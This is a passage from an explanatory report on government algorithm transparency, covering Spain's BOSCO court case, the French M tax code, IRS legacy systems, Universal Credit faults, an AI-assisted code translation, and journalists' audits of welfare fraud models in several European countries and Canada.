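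The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that ended the case, describes the evidence that had persuaded the lower courts. A senior IT official in the ministry that ran BOSCO's computers warned that attackers could study the code to find a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw unknown to those responsible for the system. Antivirus software would not recognize the attack and no patch would exist, so the attackers would have plenty of time. They might reach linked tax and social security records, or data about applicants' disabilities and experience of gender-based violence. The official also worried that they would use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

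Apart from the one about cryptocurrency, these fears are reasonable. BOSCO handled sensitive information about people who could be badly hurt if it leaked, and the ministry had not designed the program for publication. The government's lawyer also argued that nobody needed the code to get justice, because BOSCO was only a tool and the courts could still review the decision it helped to produce. This argument is less convincing, because few of the Arkansas appeals succeeded while recipients could not find out how the formula worked.

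On September 11, 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code. Civio, the winning party, summarizes the court's main reasons. The court agreed that publication can create security risks, but held that a government can generally foresee them and design its software to address them. The lower courts had accepted the officials' warnings without weighing them against the public interest in this program. If the mere possibility of an undiscovered flaw justified secrecy, no one could ever obtain public source code. The judges also thought that outside scrutiny might improve security by exposing flaws sooner, although they called that benefit as hypothetical as the risk. They noted that the program was separate from the applicants' personal data, and that Civio had asked only for the program.

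The court found the intellectual property argument less persuasive. The state owned BOSCO and was not selling it, and the government never explained how disclosure would harm it. Cofone and Strandburg reason similarly about software that officials write for themselves. The court gave particular weight to the fact that BOSCO made decisions automatically. An error in the program can deny the discount to thousands of applicants, while a clerk's mistake affects only one.

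Civio had asked, as a fallback, for a narrower order covering only the code that makes the decision, so that it could compare that code with the law. Such an order would have kept the connections to other databases secret, and it is probably the best answer to the IT official's warning. A government could separate the two from the start by putting the eligibility rules in one file that anyone may read and the network details in another.

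Civio won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, and it listed enforcement of the ruling among its goals for 2026. The delay was not unusual, since Spanish public bodies had failed to obey more than a thousand transparency rulings between 2015 and March 2025, according to the same report. In August 2026, *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) described Civio's plans to map resistance to the judgment and file new requests, but did not mention a handover or any findings from the code. Eight years after Civio's request, the only public evidence of what the code contains is the errors that Civio found without it.

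Other Spanish authorities have repeated the grounds that the court rejected. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (September 2026) reported on an AI system that matches unemployed people with job offers in Galicia. The regional government and the region's transparency commission refused to share the model, saying that publication would cost them their "return on investment" and cause unspecified security problems. Civio has challenged the refusal in Galicia's high court. A regional employment service might conceivably hope to license its model to other regions, but it has a public duty to match people with jobs whether or not anyone buys the model.

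### Error rates as a first disclosure

An agency that asks for secrecy is also the one that disclosure might embarrass. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which someone who is supposed to act for others has interests of their own. Here the public is the principal and the agency or vendor is the agent. The agency or vendor may be sincere in claiming a need for secrecy, or it may be hiding bias, waste or careless design, and outsiders cannot tell which.

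A current American lawsuit shows how the interests can diverge. In March 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, for records of a programme in several states that uses AI to evaluate requests for medical care (EFF, 2026). The programme pays the companies that review the requests a share of the money they save by preventing care they judge wasteful. They may therefore gain from wrongly stopping useful treatments as well as from stopping useless ones. The public needs to know how often each happens, which does not require access to the code.

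Cofone and Strandburg propose that agencies start by disclosing this kind of information, including how often a system errs, in which direction, and for which groups. If errors fall much more heavily on one group, or run mostly one way, the law would presume that the agency must disclose more. The agency could rebut the presumption by explaining the pattern. Because the error rates would only prompt further questions, not prove discrimination, nobody would have to settle in advance which mathematical definition of fairness is right.

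Suppose the imaginary town that pays a heating allowance refuses to publish its program but lets an independent team work through 2,000 decisions by hand. Half the applicants have lived there for years and half arrived recently.

| | Long-term residents | Recent arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who qualify | 600 | 600 |
| Of these, wrongly refused | 30 (5%) | 120 (20%) |
| Applicants who do not qualify | 400 | 400 |
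| Of these, wrongly paid | 20 (5%) | 8 (2%) |
| All errors | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 128 of 1,000 (12.8%) |

The town could truthfully say that its program is right 91 percent of the time, since it made 178 errors in 2,000 decisions. But among people who qualify, recent arrivals are four times as likely as long-term residents to be wrongly refused. The errors also help the town's budget. At 40 a month each, the 150 wrongful refusals save it 6,000 a month, while the 28 wrongful payments cost it 1,120.

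Publishing this table would reveal little, because nobody can work out from a 20 percent error rate what to write on the form, and no rival company could rebuild the program from it. The town would then have to explain the difference. The program may be refusing anyone whose previous council has not sent its records, in which case the town can say so and fix the problem. If the town has no explanation, it would have to disclose its rules about residence and records, possibly to an auditor first and then to the public.

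The method depends on knowing the right answers. Here the by-law defines who qualifies, so a careful person can check whether each decision was correct. In Houston nobody had an agreed measure of how good each teacher was, so there was no error rate to publish. Fraud prediction is difficult for another reason, because inspectors normally learn the truth only about the households they visit. They would have to visit some at random to find out what the system had missed.

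Even where the right answers are known, the test detects only departures from them. In Arkansas it would have exposed the two software faults, but not the state's decision to assign too few hours to a group, because the program applied those hours as instructed. The test is also less reliable for small groups. If only 20 of the town's recent arrivals had qualified, four wrongful refusals instead of one could easily be due to chance. An agency with a reason to hide its errors also has a reason to undercount them, so someone else should choose the sample and do the counting.

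### Where withholding is still justified

A tax office can reasonably keep its current audit thresholds from taxpayers, as long as an outside auditor sees them. A vendor that sells a standard product in a competitive market can fairly keep its source code from rivals, but not from an independent tester bound to confidentiality. A ministry should not publish passwords or details of a flaw it has not yet repaired, and it should never publish applicants' personal records. These grounds justify withholding particular information from particular people, sometimes only for a few weeks, but they do not justify hiding a system's existence or its error rates.

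Fraud flags are a harder case because an inspector who tells a household exactly why the system picked it also reveals what to conceal next time. But if she gives no reason, inspectors may repeatedly visit an innocent family because of an error in its file that it could have corrected. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* may be the best available compromise. A court or data protection authority sees the full explanation and decides how much of it the family can have. This protects the family only if someone at the court or authority can understand what the agency sends.

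## When does hand-written code become unreadable in practice?

A court that orders an agency to hand over its code may still be unable to find out what the code does, even if all of it is hand-written rules. A court-appointed expert can usually explain any single line, but an applicant's result depends on how thousands of lines interact, and the people who understood those interactions may have retired.

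### How clear rules combine into an obscure program

The imaginary town's heating allowance starts at 40 a month. One rule adds 10 for anyone with a lung disease, and another halves the allowance for anyone who lives with a working adult. Mrs Hale has a lung disease and lives with her working son. She gets 25 if the program adds first and 30 if it halves first. Both rules are clear, but a reader can't tell from them which the program applies first. The order depends on where a programmer put the lines, which may be in two different files.

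Now suppose the allowance has 40 rules, each asking a yes-or-no question about the household. A path through the program is one complete set of answers. Each added rule doubles the number of paths, so there are 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion. A clerk checking one path a second nonstop would need almost 35,000 years. A computer could run a million a second and finish in 13 days, but someone would still have to work out from the by-law the correct result for each path.

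Many programs of this size are still easy to read because most of their rules don't affect each other. If the 40 rules form four separate groups of ten, for income, health, housing and residence, a reader can study one group at a time. Each group has 1,024 paths, for a total of 4,096. If a programmer then settles a complaint with a one-line patch that makes one health rule check a result from the income group, in the worst case a reader has to study those two groups together, and the total rises to 1,050,624 paths.

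Programmers add such patches for decades because the law keeps changing. The programmer who added a line knew why, but her successor does not know what else relies on it, so he leaves it alone and writes another line to work around it.

### Knowing the method, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel discusses the same problem in scientific software. Climate models combine separate models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and programmers join them with "kludges", local fixes that work but have no theoretical justification. Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training, and gives a three-part answer to the question of what a skilled person with full access can know about such a program.

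Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program uses, meaning the general rules that turn its inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. A person can have any of these without the others. In Arkansas, for example, Brant Fries knew the care-hours method thoroughly but not how the vendor's code implemented it.

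A programmer who can trace one resident's file through nine thousand patched rules has some run transparency but may lack structural transparency. Tracing more files might not help. Creel points out that following every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime, and that even a complete trace would not show how the steps interact or how much each contributed to the result.

People therefore need different kinds of transparency. A claimant disputing one payment mainly needs run transparency. The British postmasters whom the Post Office accused of theft, using evidence from its Horizon accounting software, mainly needed it too. A legislator who wants to know how a change in the law will affect everybody needs to understand the program's structure.

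Writing a program twice can expose hidden faults in its structure. Creel describes how cosmologists calculated the same quantity with two standard software packages, compared the answers, and found coding errors that nobody in the field had known about. Outsiders came to understand the French income tax through a similar comparison on a much larger scale.

### The French income-tax program

The French tax code runs to roughly 3,500 pages. The public finances directorate (DGFiP) calculates each household's income tax with a program written largely in M, a language it designed for the purpose in 1990. M is relatively simple, since it consists of variables and formulas and has no open-ended loops. Even so, the 2018 rules filled 92,000 lines in 48 files and used 27,113 variables.

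After many freedom-of-information requests, the DGFiP published most of these rules, but outsiders could not use them to reproduce anyone's tax bill. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) explain in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* that the directorate had not released its compiler, the program that turns M into instructions a computer can run. Without it, nobody outside knew exactly what some M formulas meant. The directorate had also withheld 35,000 lines of code in another language, C.

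The C code began as a workaround. In the 1990s the DGFiP wanted to run the tax rules twice with slightly different settings, so that taxpayers could see the effect of a reform. M, its own language, could not express this, and the DGFiP lacked the expertise to extend it. Its programmers wrote the extra logic in C instead, and over the years they added special cases, many of which ran the M rules again. The DGFiP kept the C code secret because it feared that someone could exploit a security flaw by entering malicious data on a tax form. Secrecy and complexity thus reinforced each other, because outsiders could not see the code that made the program harder to follow.

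Much of the remaining difficulty came from blank boxes on the tax form. In M, a blank is different from zero. Adding a blank to a number leaves the number unchanged, but multiplying a number by a blank gives a blank, and any condition that depends on a blank is also blank. Programmers therefore wrote "+ 0" after some variables, which looks pointless but turns a blank into a zero.

Merigoux and colleagues give a simplified rule in which households with more than two children may get a larger tax break and everyone else gets a minimum one. If a childless couple leaves the box for children empty, a "+ 0" in the code turns the blank into 0, so the program compares 0 with 2 and grants the minimum. Without the "+ 0", the comparison produces a blank, the tax break becomes a blank too, and the couple gets nothing. A new programmer who removed the "+ 0" as redundant would therefore raise such couples'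 taxes.

The rounding was also unusual. To round a positive amount, M adds 0.50005 and drops the decimals, so 10.49996 becomes 11, whereas ordinary rounding gives 10. No reader could have guessed this from the tax code or the published rules.

The researchers took more than a year to work out how M behaved. They first typed invented households by hand into the directorate's public online calculator, revising their account of the language until its answers matched the calculator's. This persuaded officials to take them seriously. The DGFiP then let them read the compiler's code and the secret C code in its offices, on condition that they took no information away. They later wrote their own compiler, Mlang, and a small companion language that could replace the C.

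Knowing what M meant also made it possible to simplify the program. The full calculation came to 656,020 instructions, which Mlang cut to 553 for couples who report only their marital status and salaries. A program that nobody can understand as a whole may therefore contain a fairly short calculation for a household with simple finances, although finding it took specialists a year.

The researchers checked Mlang against test cases that the DGFiP's lawyers write by hand every year. Mlang gave the expected result in all 476 usable cases. It also matched the old program on 1,267 random variations of these cases, but the variations were too similar to the originals to test much that was new. So the researchers used a tool that searches for inputs likely to exercise neglected parts of a program. It generated about 30,000 valid households, which they reduced to 275 informative ones. These ran formulas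 that the official tests had not, and exposed a few bugs in Mlang.

This is strong evidence that the two programs agree, but much weaker evidence that either follows the law. The only connection to the law is the lawyers' work on 476 cases, and the program has 2,459 possible inputs. The researchers also never received the tests for tax that the state recalculates after an audit.

The DGFiP approved a move to Mlang, and Merigoux and colleagues expected it to process every French tax return within a few years. MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler*, the project's public page, says that the directorate now publishes its M code regularly, but that nobody legally guarantees the compiler's output. The page has been read-only since January 2026, though the work may simply have moved elsewhere.

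### Sixty years of American tax records

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, which dates from the 1960s. Its programmers wrote it in COBOL, an early business language, and in assembly language, in which each line performs a very small step, such as copying a number from one place to another. A reader may have to go through many lines of assembly code before finding anything that resembles a tax rule.

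The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has warned about the file for years. GAO's *Information Technology*, a review of the IRS's modernization plans, calls the language archaic and says it requires specialized skills. The trade publication MeriTalk quotes GAO as saying "fewer and fewer programmers" know COBOL, and reports that the IRS has spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to update the file.

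The IRS cannot stop using the file while it works on a replacement, and Congress keeps changing the tax law. John Koskinen, a former commissioner, compared the job to fixing a plane in flight, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024). At one point the IRS suspended two projects essential to the replacement and moved the staff elsewhere, which left its 2030 target in doubt. By 2024 it had made progress converting the old code to Java, a newer language, and was testing the result. In May 2025 Treasury officials told congressional staff that the IRS would stop modernizing the code and maintain the old systems. But Government Executive (2026) reports that the IRS put its new processing engine into production in 2025, though more work remained. Either the plan changed again or the briefing described only part of it.

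The master file is an extreme case, but other agencies also depend on old code. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) surveyed ageing systems across the government and identified 11 of the most critical. The agencies running eight of them had not fully documented plans to modernize. According to MeriTalk, the 11 systems were between 23 and 60 years old, and eight used outdated languages. Age and language are only a rough guide to code complexity. An old program with a good manual may be easier to understand than a recent one without, and GAO's figures do not show whether anyone on the staff can still explain what the code does.

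### Universal Credit

Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, is much newer. Its regulations date from 2013, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs it largely through online accounts. *You reap what you code* (2023), a report by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), compares the law with the way the system works. It draws on about 2,500 cases from welfare advisers, interviews with advisers and claimants, and more than 50 freedom-of-information requests.

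One fault affected the extra amount a claimant can get for a child once the DWP has verified the child's details. The software let officials verify only a family's whole declaration, so a mother who had proof for her 12-year-old but was waiting for a college to confirm her 17-year-old's place got nothing extra for either. One family with four children lost about £1,500 a month for three months over a single uncorrected detail about one child that made no difference to what they were owed. The DWP told CPAG that this was a "design issue", not a policy or legal decision. Officials could avoid the problem by telling parents to declare the unverified child separately, but many apparently did not know this.

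Another fault affected carers. Someone who gets carer's allowance, a separate benefit, is normally entitled to a carer's supplement within Universal Credit. The software deducted the allowance from people's payments, pound for pound, but did not add the supplement unless they reported separately that they were carers. The DWP already held this information, and the law required the department to use it for both the deduction and the supplement. In June 2022 the responsible minister, Chloe Smith, wrote that there was "no quick solution" and that any improvement would have to compete with other changes.

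A third problem was the on-screen form officials used. In *You reap what you code*, an article introducing the CPAG report she co-wrote, Mears explains that claimants who report a change late usually get any increase only from the month they report it. The law makes an exception when the change is a new award of certain other benefits. If a woman's carer's allowance started in March and she tells the DWP in July, her supplement should still be backdated to March. Officials handled both situations through a single form called "late reporting of a change", which included a question about why the claimant was late. Mears suggests this is partly why they kept starting the supplement from the wrong month.

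CPAG's cases came from advisers who had noticed something wrong, so they do not show how common these errors were, but the DWP's replies confirm the first two faults. None of the three faults involved a legal rule that was hard to understand, and CPAG found them without reading the source code. However, the researchers often could not establish the cause. Mears writes that they struggled to tell whether a repeated mistake came from an official, a programming error or a misleading screen. When they asked for pictures of other internal forms, the DWP said it could not provide them because the system was "dynamic" and "branching". That may be accurate, but the DWP could still have supplied examples, as it had done in its training materials.

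### What AI has changed

By 2026, AI could do much of the work of translating a large program. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the AI model Claude translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude at a time worked on the 535,496 lines of code. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

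Sumner was confident in the result largely because of tests. Bun already had about 60,000 of them, which made over a million individual checks and worked whatever language Bun was written in. Other copies of Claude, which had not seen the translator's reasoning, also searched each change for errors. The new version passed every test before Sumner adopted it, but it still introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed.

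Most of these arose where code looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also performed a step the program needed. Zig ran the line every time, but Rust leaves checks of that type out of the version built for users, so the step was lost too. France's "+ 0" could mislead a translator in much the same way.

A faithful translation also copies old mistakes. Claude carried over an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and a change elsewhere in the translation caused that error to crash the program. If Arkansas had asked an AI to translate its care-hours program, even a perfect translation would have kept the error that miscoded cerebral palsy.

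Public agencies are likely to have a harder time than Sumner did. He wrote the first version of Bun himself and could explain what it was meant to do, whereas the programmers who wrote the 1960s master file have presumably retired. The DGFiP's 476 usable tests did not cover all of its program. An AI could write thousands more by running the old program and recording its answers, but those tests would treat every existing error as correct, so somebody would still have to compare the answers with the statute.

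The IRS is the clearest example of a public agency turning to AI for this work. At the May 2025 briefing, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting project, said they were excited about using AI to handle old technology. That December, eleven members of Congress led by Moore and DelBene (2025) asked the IRS which COBOL systems it was using AI on, who approved the code, and how it looked for hidden errors that standard testing might miss. They doubted that AI could write reliable code, citing a study from earlier that year. The Bun translation, five months later, suggests that this doubt is out of date, but their questions about checking the code still apply.

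Outsiders have little information for judging the IRS's work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the agency in June 2025. The IRS did not have to report 65 of them publicly because they were either too sensitive or still in research and development. No public agency appears to have published a measured error rate for AI translation of its old code. The IRS could produce one by running the old and new programs on the same year's returns and counting the differences in their results. A tax lawyer would then have to decide, for each kind of difference, whether the error was in the translation or the original.

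## What can outsiders learn from a learned model once they have it?

Many people conclude that publishing a learned model would tell outsiders little, because it has no lines of code to compare with a statute, as an old tax program does. Journalists and campaigners have tested this on welfare systems in four European countries, working from very different materials. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, did most of this work. Researchers have also studied a Canadian visa system for which the government published documentation.

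| System | Model and inputs | What outsiders obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, welfare fraud | 500 combined decision trees, 315 inputs | Training code, the working model and, by accident, training data without the fraud results |
| France, overpaid family benefits | Two logistic regressions, 17 and 11 inputs | The full formula, and an internal study of who gets high scores |
| Amsterdam, welfare applications (Smart Check) | Explainable boosting machine, 15 inputs | Code, documentation and the results of tests that the city ran for them |
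| Sweden, parental benefit | Machine learning model, inputs withheld | Results of 6,129 investigations |
| Spain, sick leave | Two machine learning models, with inputs including age, gender, home area and diagnosis | The list of inputs and some performance evaluations |
| Canada, visitor visas | Decision tree, inputs not detailed | An official impact assessment and a peer review |

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to pick roughly 1,000 of them a year for investigation. The model runs each person's record through 500 small decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine tests to the record and produces a value that corrects some of the errors left by earlier trees. The model adds up the values and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

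Lighthouse needed nearly two years to get the materials. Rotterdam first released the training code, a list of the inputs and its own performance tests, and later the working model. It withheld the training data on privacy grounds but sent charts of it. The reporters found the underlying records, without names, in the code of the web page that displayed the charts. They had contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave them this much.

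The documents alone showed that the model, by the city's own evaluation, was only 50 percent better at predicting fraud than picking people at random, and that its inputs included caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. They also showed that the city had written a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age or district. The city confirmed that it had never used the script.

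### Changing one input at a time

A tester can learn how an input affects the model's score, without tracing the model's decision trees, by running it on two invented people who differ only in that input. Suppose Ms Jansen's record has a value for each of the 315 inputs, and the model gives her a score of 0.50. The tester copies the record, changes "woman" to "man", leaves the other 314 values alone and runs the model again. If the copy scores 0.48, being recorded as a woman added 0.02 to Ms Jansen's score.

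One person's result may be unusual, so Lighthouse did this with the whole training dataset. It made one copy in which everyone was a man and another in which everyone was a woman, then scored both. The women's copy scored almost 0.02 higher on average, a small difference, but enough people were close to the cut-off for it to matter. About 11.3 percent of the women's copy exceeded the cut-off, against 9 percent of the men's, which made women 1.25 times as likely to be flagged. Age mattered much more. Changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559.

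Comparing these results with the scores of the unaltered records shows whether an input itself accounts for a difference between groups. The real women in the data scored only about 0.01 higher than the real men, so other information in their records must have been lowering their scores. Parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times the expected rate, but when the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the rate was only 1.09 times the expected one. Most of the difference therefore came from other inputs that go with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship.

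The method can miss combinations. Suppose the imaginary town that pays a heating allowance has a model that gives these scores to otherwise identical households:

| | Same bank account | New bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Same address | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| New address | 0.40 | 0.60 |

For a household in the top left corner, changing the address and bank account together adds 0.20, but changing either one alone has no effect. A tester who changes only one at a time may conclude that the model ignores both.

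Lighthouse therefore tested some combinations too. In Rotterdam, being a woman raised the average score by 0.022 for people without children and by 0.018 for people with children, so the effect of gender depended slightly on parenthood. But 315 inputs make 49,455 pairs and more than five million groups of three, and a tree with nine questions can combine more than three inputs. The reporters could not test every combination, so they built a few profiles from their earlier results and from interviews with people whom the city had investigated. This method can find only the combinations that somebody thinks to try. In one comparison, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

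Some of the invented people could not exist. If a tester changes "has children" to yes but leaves the number of children at zero, the resulting score doesn't apply to any real person. Lighthouse read the city's code and data, found more than 130 links like this between inputs, and changed linked inputs together. Some odd cases probably remained, such as people over 60 with very young children.

The method also doesn't explain why the model treats an input as it does. For age, the training data provides a partial explanation. A representative sample would have included about 880 people under 27, but Rotterdam's had 52, so the data contained little evidence about young people even though age was the model's most important input. The selection of cases may have distorted other patterns. Some people were in the data because of anonymous tips, others because the city had investigated a whole group,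 such as the young men in one neighbourhood. If tips uncovered more fraud than the other selection methods and more often concerned women, the model would have learned to associate women with fraud even if they committed no more of it than men.

Lighthouse could show that the model gave women higher scores, but it could not check whether women with a given score had broken the rules as often as men with the same score, because it never got the results of the investigations. The city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. Officials also admitted that they did not know the meaning of a language code of 0, which many recipients had.

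### The French formula

France's national family-benefits fund, CNAF, has scored households since 2010, according to Amnesty International's *France* (2024). *CAF*, a page by the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, quotes a former director who called the algorithm "the opposite of discrimination" because "no one can explain why a file is targeted". The group obtained and published two old versions of the code. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), also by the group, reports that CNAF refused to release the version in use until January 15, 2026, when it published a new one that its local offices had just started using.

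The former director's claim does not hold for the new version, a logistic regression that multiplies a household's odds of having been overpaid by a fixed number for each of its characteristics. CNAF is looking for overpayments of at least 600 euros that have lasted six months or more. CAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the explanatory note that came with the code, lists the multipliers. There are two sets because the state has begun filling in people's income on some benefit forms and expects this to reduce mistakes. The set with 17 inputs covers the months before this change, and the set with 11 covers the months after it.

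A household with a 10 percent risk under the newer set has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. A child over 19 multiplies the odds by 2.1, giving 0.233, or a risk of about 19 percent. If the household also gets more than 250 euros a month of the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low earners, the odds are multiplied by another 2.6 and the risk reaches about 38 percent. Anyone can check this with a calculator. Each multiplier is the same for every household, so there are no hidden combinations to search for.

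The note also gives reasons for the multipliers. For example, parents of a child over 19 may forget to report that the child has started earning. CNAF tried 18 and 20 as the age limit before choosing 19 because it fitted the data best. Selbst and Barocas would consult this sort of developers' record, which gives critics specific claims to dispute.

Critics began doing so within about two weeks. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), filed with France's highest administrative court on January 30, set out which characteristics raised the score and by how much, and argued that many of them amounted to illegal discrimination. The critics had also read the code and found that one multiplier applied only to students over 16, a detail missing from the note. They still could not tell from the note whether income was measured per person or per household. CNAF had not yet given them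 the 2018 version, which was in use when they brought the case.

The formula shows much less about whom the score affects. CNAF left out gender and nationality, so changing either in a test would not change the score. Yet a CNAF study of all claimants in 2024, which La Quadrature obtained separately, found that single mothers and households with a member from outside the EU were over-represented in the top 5 percent of scores. Other inputs, such as family benefits and income, can produce this result. CNAF has disputed the study's reliability in court, although its own statisticians carried it out. Nobody could have determined from the multipliers alone whether these groups were over-represented, because that depends on which characteristics real households have.

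How inspectors use the scores also matters. CNAF's note says that inspectors may depart from the ranked list and that a full evaluation needs data from actual use. La Quadrature quotes minutes of CNAF's ethics committee, which say that inspectors check almost every file in the top 1 percent.

### Amsterdam's readable model

In January 2023, Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for the documents and code of Smart Check, a model the city was developing to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city agreed immediately, which surprised the reporters, who had fought for over a year to get such material elsewhere. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a glass-box model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs. It had 15 inputs and flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

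Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters designed the tests, the city ran them on the real data, and the reporters got back only totals for each group. The city could have sent false figures, though the reporters saw no sign that it had. It also couldn't exactly reproduce its earlier split between training and test data. Still, the reporters got a count of how often the model was wrong about each group, which they had lacked in Rotterdam.

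The original model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7 percent of those with it. But among the people it flagged, the model was wrong about 39.6 percent of Dutch citizens and 33.3 percent of non-citizens. Outsiders with access to the model could establish both facts, but not which of them should count as unfair. The city chose the first measure and reweighted the training data until the gap between people of Western and non-Western nationality had almost disappeared.

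The city then used the model on all new applications between June and August 2023, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, when the city had wanted fewer, and that November the city announced it was shelving the pilot. Lighthouse could explain the extra investigations fairly easily. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, compared with about 7 percent that staff normally flagged, so the cut-off was probably too low. Neither the reporters nor the city seems to have found the cause of the reversed bias. Smart Check's curves show how it scores an application, but not how that summer's applicants differed from earlier ones.

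### Results without a model

Over three years, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused to give Lighthouse Reports its models' code, their inputs or even the number of people they had flagged, saying that fraudsters might benefit. As a test, the reporters asked for figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it refused those too.

A separate body that supervises the agency had studied one of the models, which scored parents claiming benefit for staying home with a sick child. It gave the reporters its data on 6,129 people investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random, so the reporters could compare the model's choices with the mistakes parents make in general. Women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men.

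In Rotterdam, Lighthouse had a working model but no fraud results, so it could tell how much gender itself changed a score but not whether the difference was justified. In Sweden it had the results but no model, so it could show that women's mistakes did not explain why they were selected more often, but not whether the model used gender or something associated with it. The supervisory body had also split the Swedish data by one characteristic at a time, so nobody could examine women with a foreign background as a group. The Swedish data is arguably more useful for auditing a fraud model, since it can show that innocent people in one group face more investigations, but repairing the model would be hard without seeing its inputs.

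Spain released less than Rotterdam but more than Sweden's agency. In 2018, its social security institute began using two models to find people who might be staying on sick leave without good reason, and the models remained largely secret for five years. Lighthouse Reports' *Spain's AI Doctor* describes how reporters spent ten months obtaining the list of inputs and some performance evaluations. Experts who read the evaluations said the models wrongly marked many people as suspicious, and senior officials conceded the models were "not accurate". A medical inspector said even those who worked with the system every day could not explain what it was. Without the models or results for each group, the reporters could not tell how an input affected a patient's score or whether the errors fell more heavily on some groups. The institute refused to answer questions about that.

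### Canada's official documentation

Canada published documents about its visitor-visa system without a lawsuit or a leak. The system sorts applications by complexity and approves the eligibility of some simple ones. It cannot refuse anyone, and officers make every final decision. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the government's impact assessment and a peer review with what applicants wrote on the discussion site Reddit.

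The peer reviewers named the method, a decision tree, and praised its transparency. They suggested experimenting with more complex models, but the immigration department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. Yet the documents do not state which facts about an applicant the tree uses or how it separates simple from complex cases. Of the impact assessment's 65 questions about risk, only nine call for a long answer. The assessment describes the algorithm as not difficult to explain, but does not explain it to applicants.

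On Reddit, people compared bank balances, passports and waiting times to work out what the department wanted. One wrote that the department had refused a friend a transit visa for a four-hour layover, partly for lack of money, although the friend had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for it. Das and colleagues conclude that the official disclosure works for auditors but does not give applicants an understanding they can use.

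The study supports that conclusion but provides limited evidence about learned models. An officer refused the transit visa, so even the complete tree would not have explained the refusal. Only about 5 percent of the 3,227 posts concerned visitor visas, and the posters rarely mentioned an algorithm. They wanted to know how much money was enough, a question about officers' standards as much as about software. Publishing the tree would at least show them why one application goes into the fast queue and another does not.

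### How much opacity remained

When outsiders could not find something out in these six cases, it was usually because somebody had withheld it. Sweden's agency could list its inputs, and Canada could publish its tree. Rotterdam could have allowed tests on its fraud results without handing over anyone's record, as Amsterdam did. Once people had a working model or formula, they could measure the effect of a single input fairly quickly, and in France they could do it by hand.

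Rotterdam's model remained partly inscrutable. Nobody can say what its 500 trees do with every combination of 315 inputs, and some combination that no reporter thought to test may still produce harmful results. But Amsterdam's unexplained reversal happened in a readable model with 15 inputs, so complexity was probably not the main reason for it. More data about the applicants in the pilot might have solved that problem, but a simpler model would not have.

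These cases may make access look more useful than it usually is. Rotterdam and Amsterdam were unusually willing to cooperate, and Lighthouse's reporters had the time and statistical skill to use what they got. A welfare recipient with the same model file would need someone to run it for her. The models were also fairly small, and their inputs, such as age and income, had ordinary meanings. Changing one input reveals much less when it is a single pixel in a photograph or one word in a long letter.

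## Is "black box" an accurate name for these systems?

People often call systems like these "black boxes". The name fits Rotterdam's 500 decision trees fairly well, but it fits Arkansas's flowchart and Spain's BOSCO poorly, because a specialist could have read either one if the government had disclosed it.

In engineering, a black box is a device known only by its inputs and outputs. Because this definition leaves open why the inside is unknown, the term came to cover secrecy, complexity and observers' lack of expertise. Cofone and Strandburg quote the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and his co-authors on its use in stories about technological harm: "The black box is a trade secret. It's inscrutable. It's both." Frank Pasquale's 2015 book *The Black Box Society* has "secret algorithms" in its subtitle, while Rystrøm and colleagues reserve the term for learned models that even experts cannot usefully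 inspect.

The meaning of "black box" can shift within a single article. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) applies the phrase to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, because its owner keeps the formula secret. It also applies the phrase to complicated machine learning tools and to human judges. A court order could reveal the COMPAS formula, but it could not make those tools or a judge's reasoning understandable.

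### What researchers mean by "AI in government"

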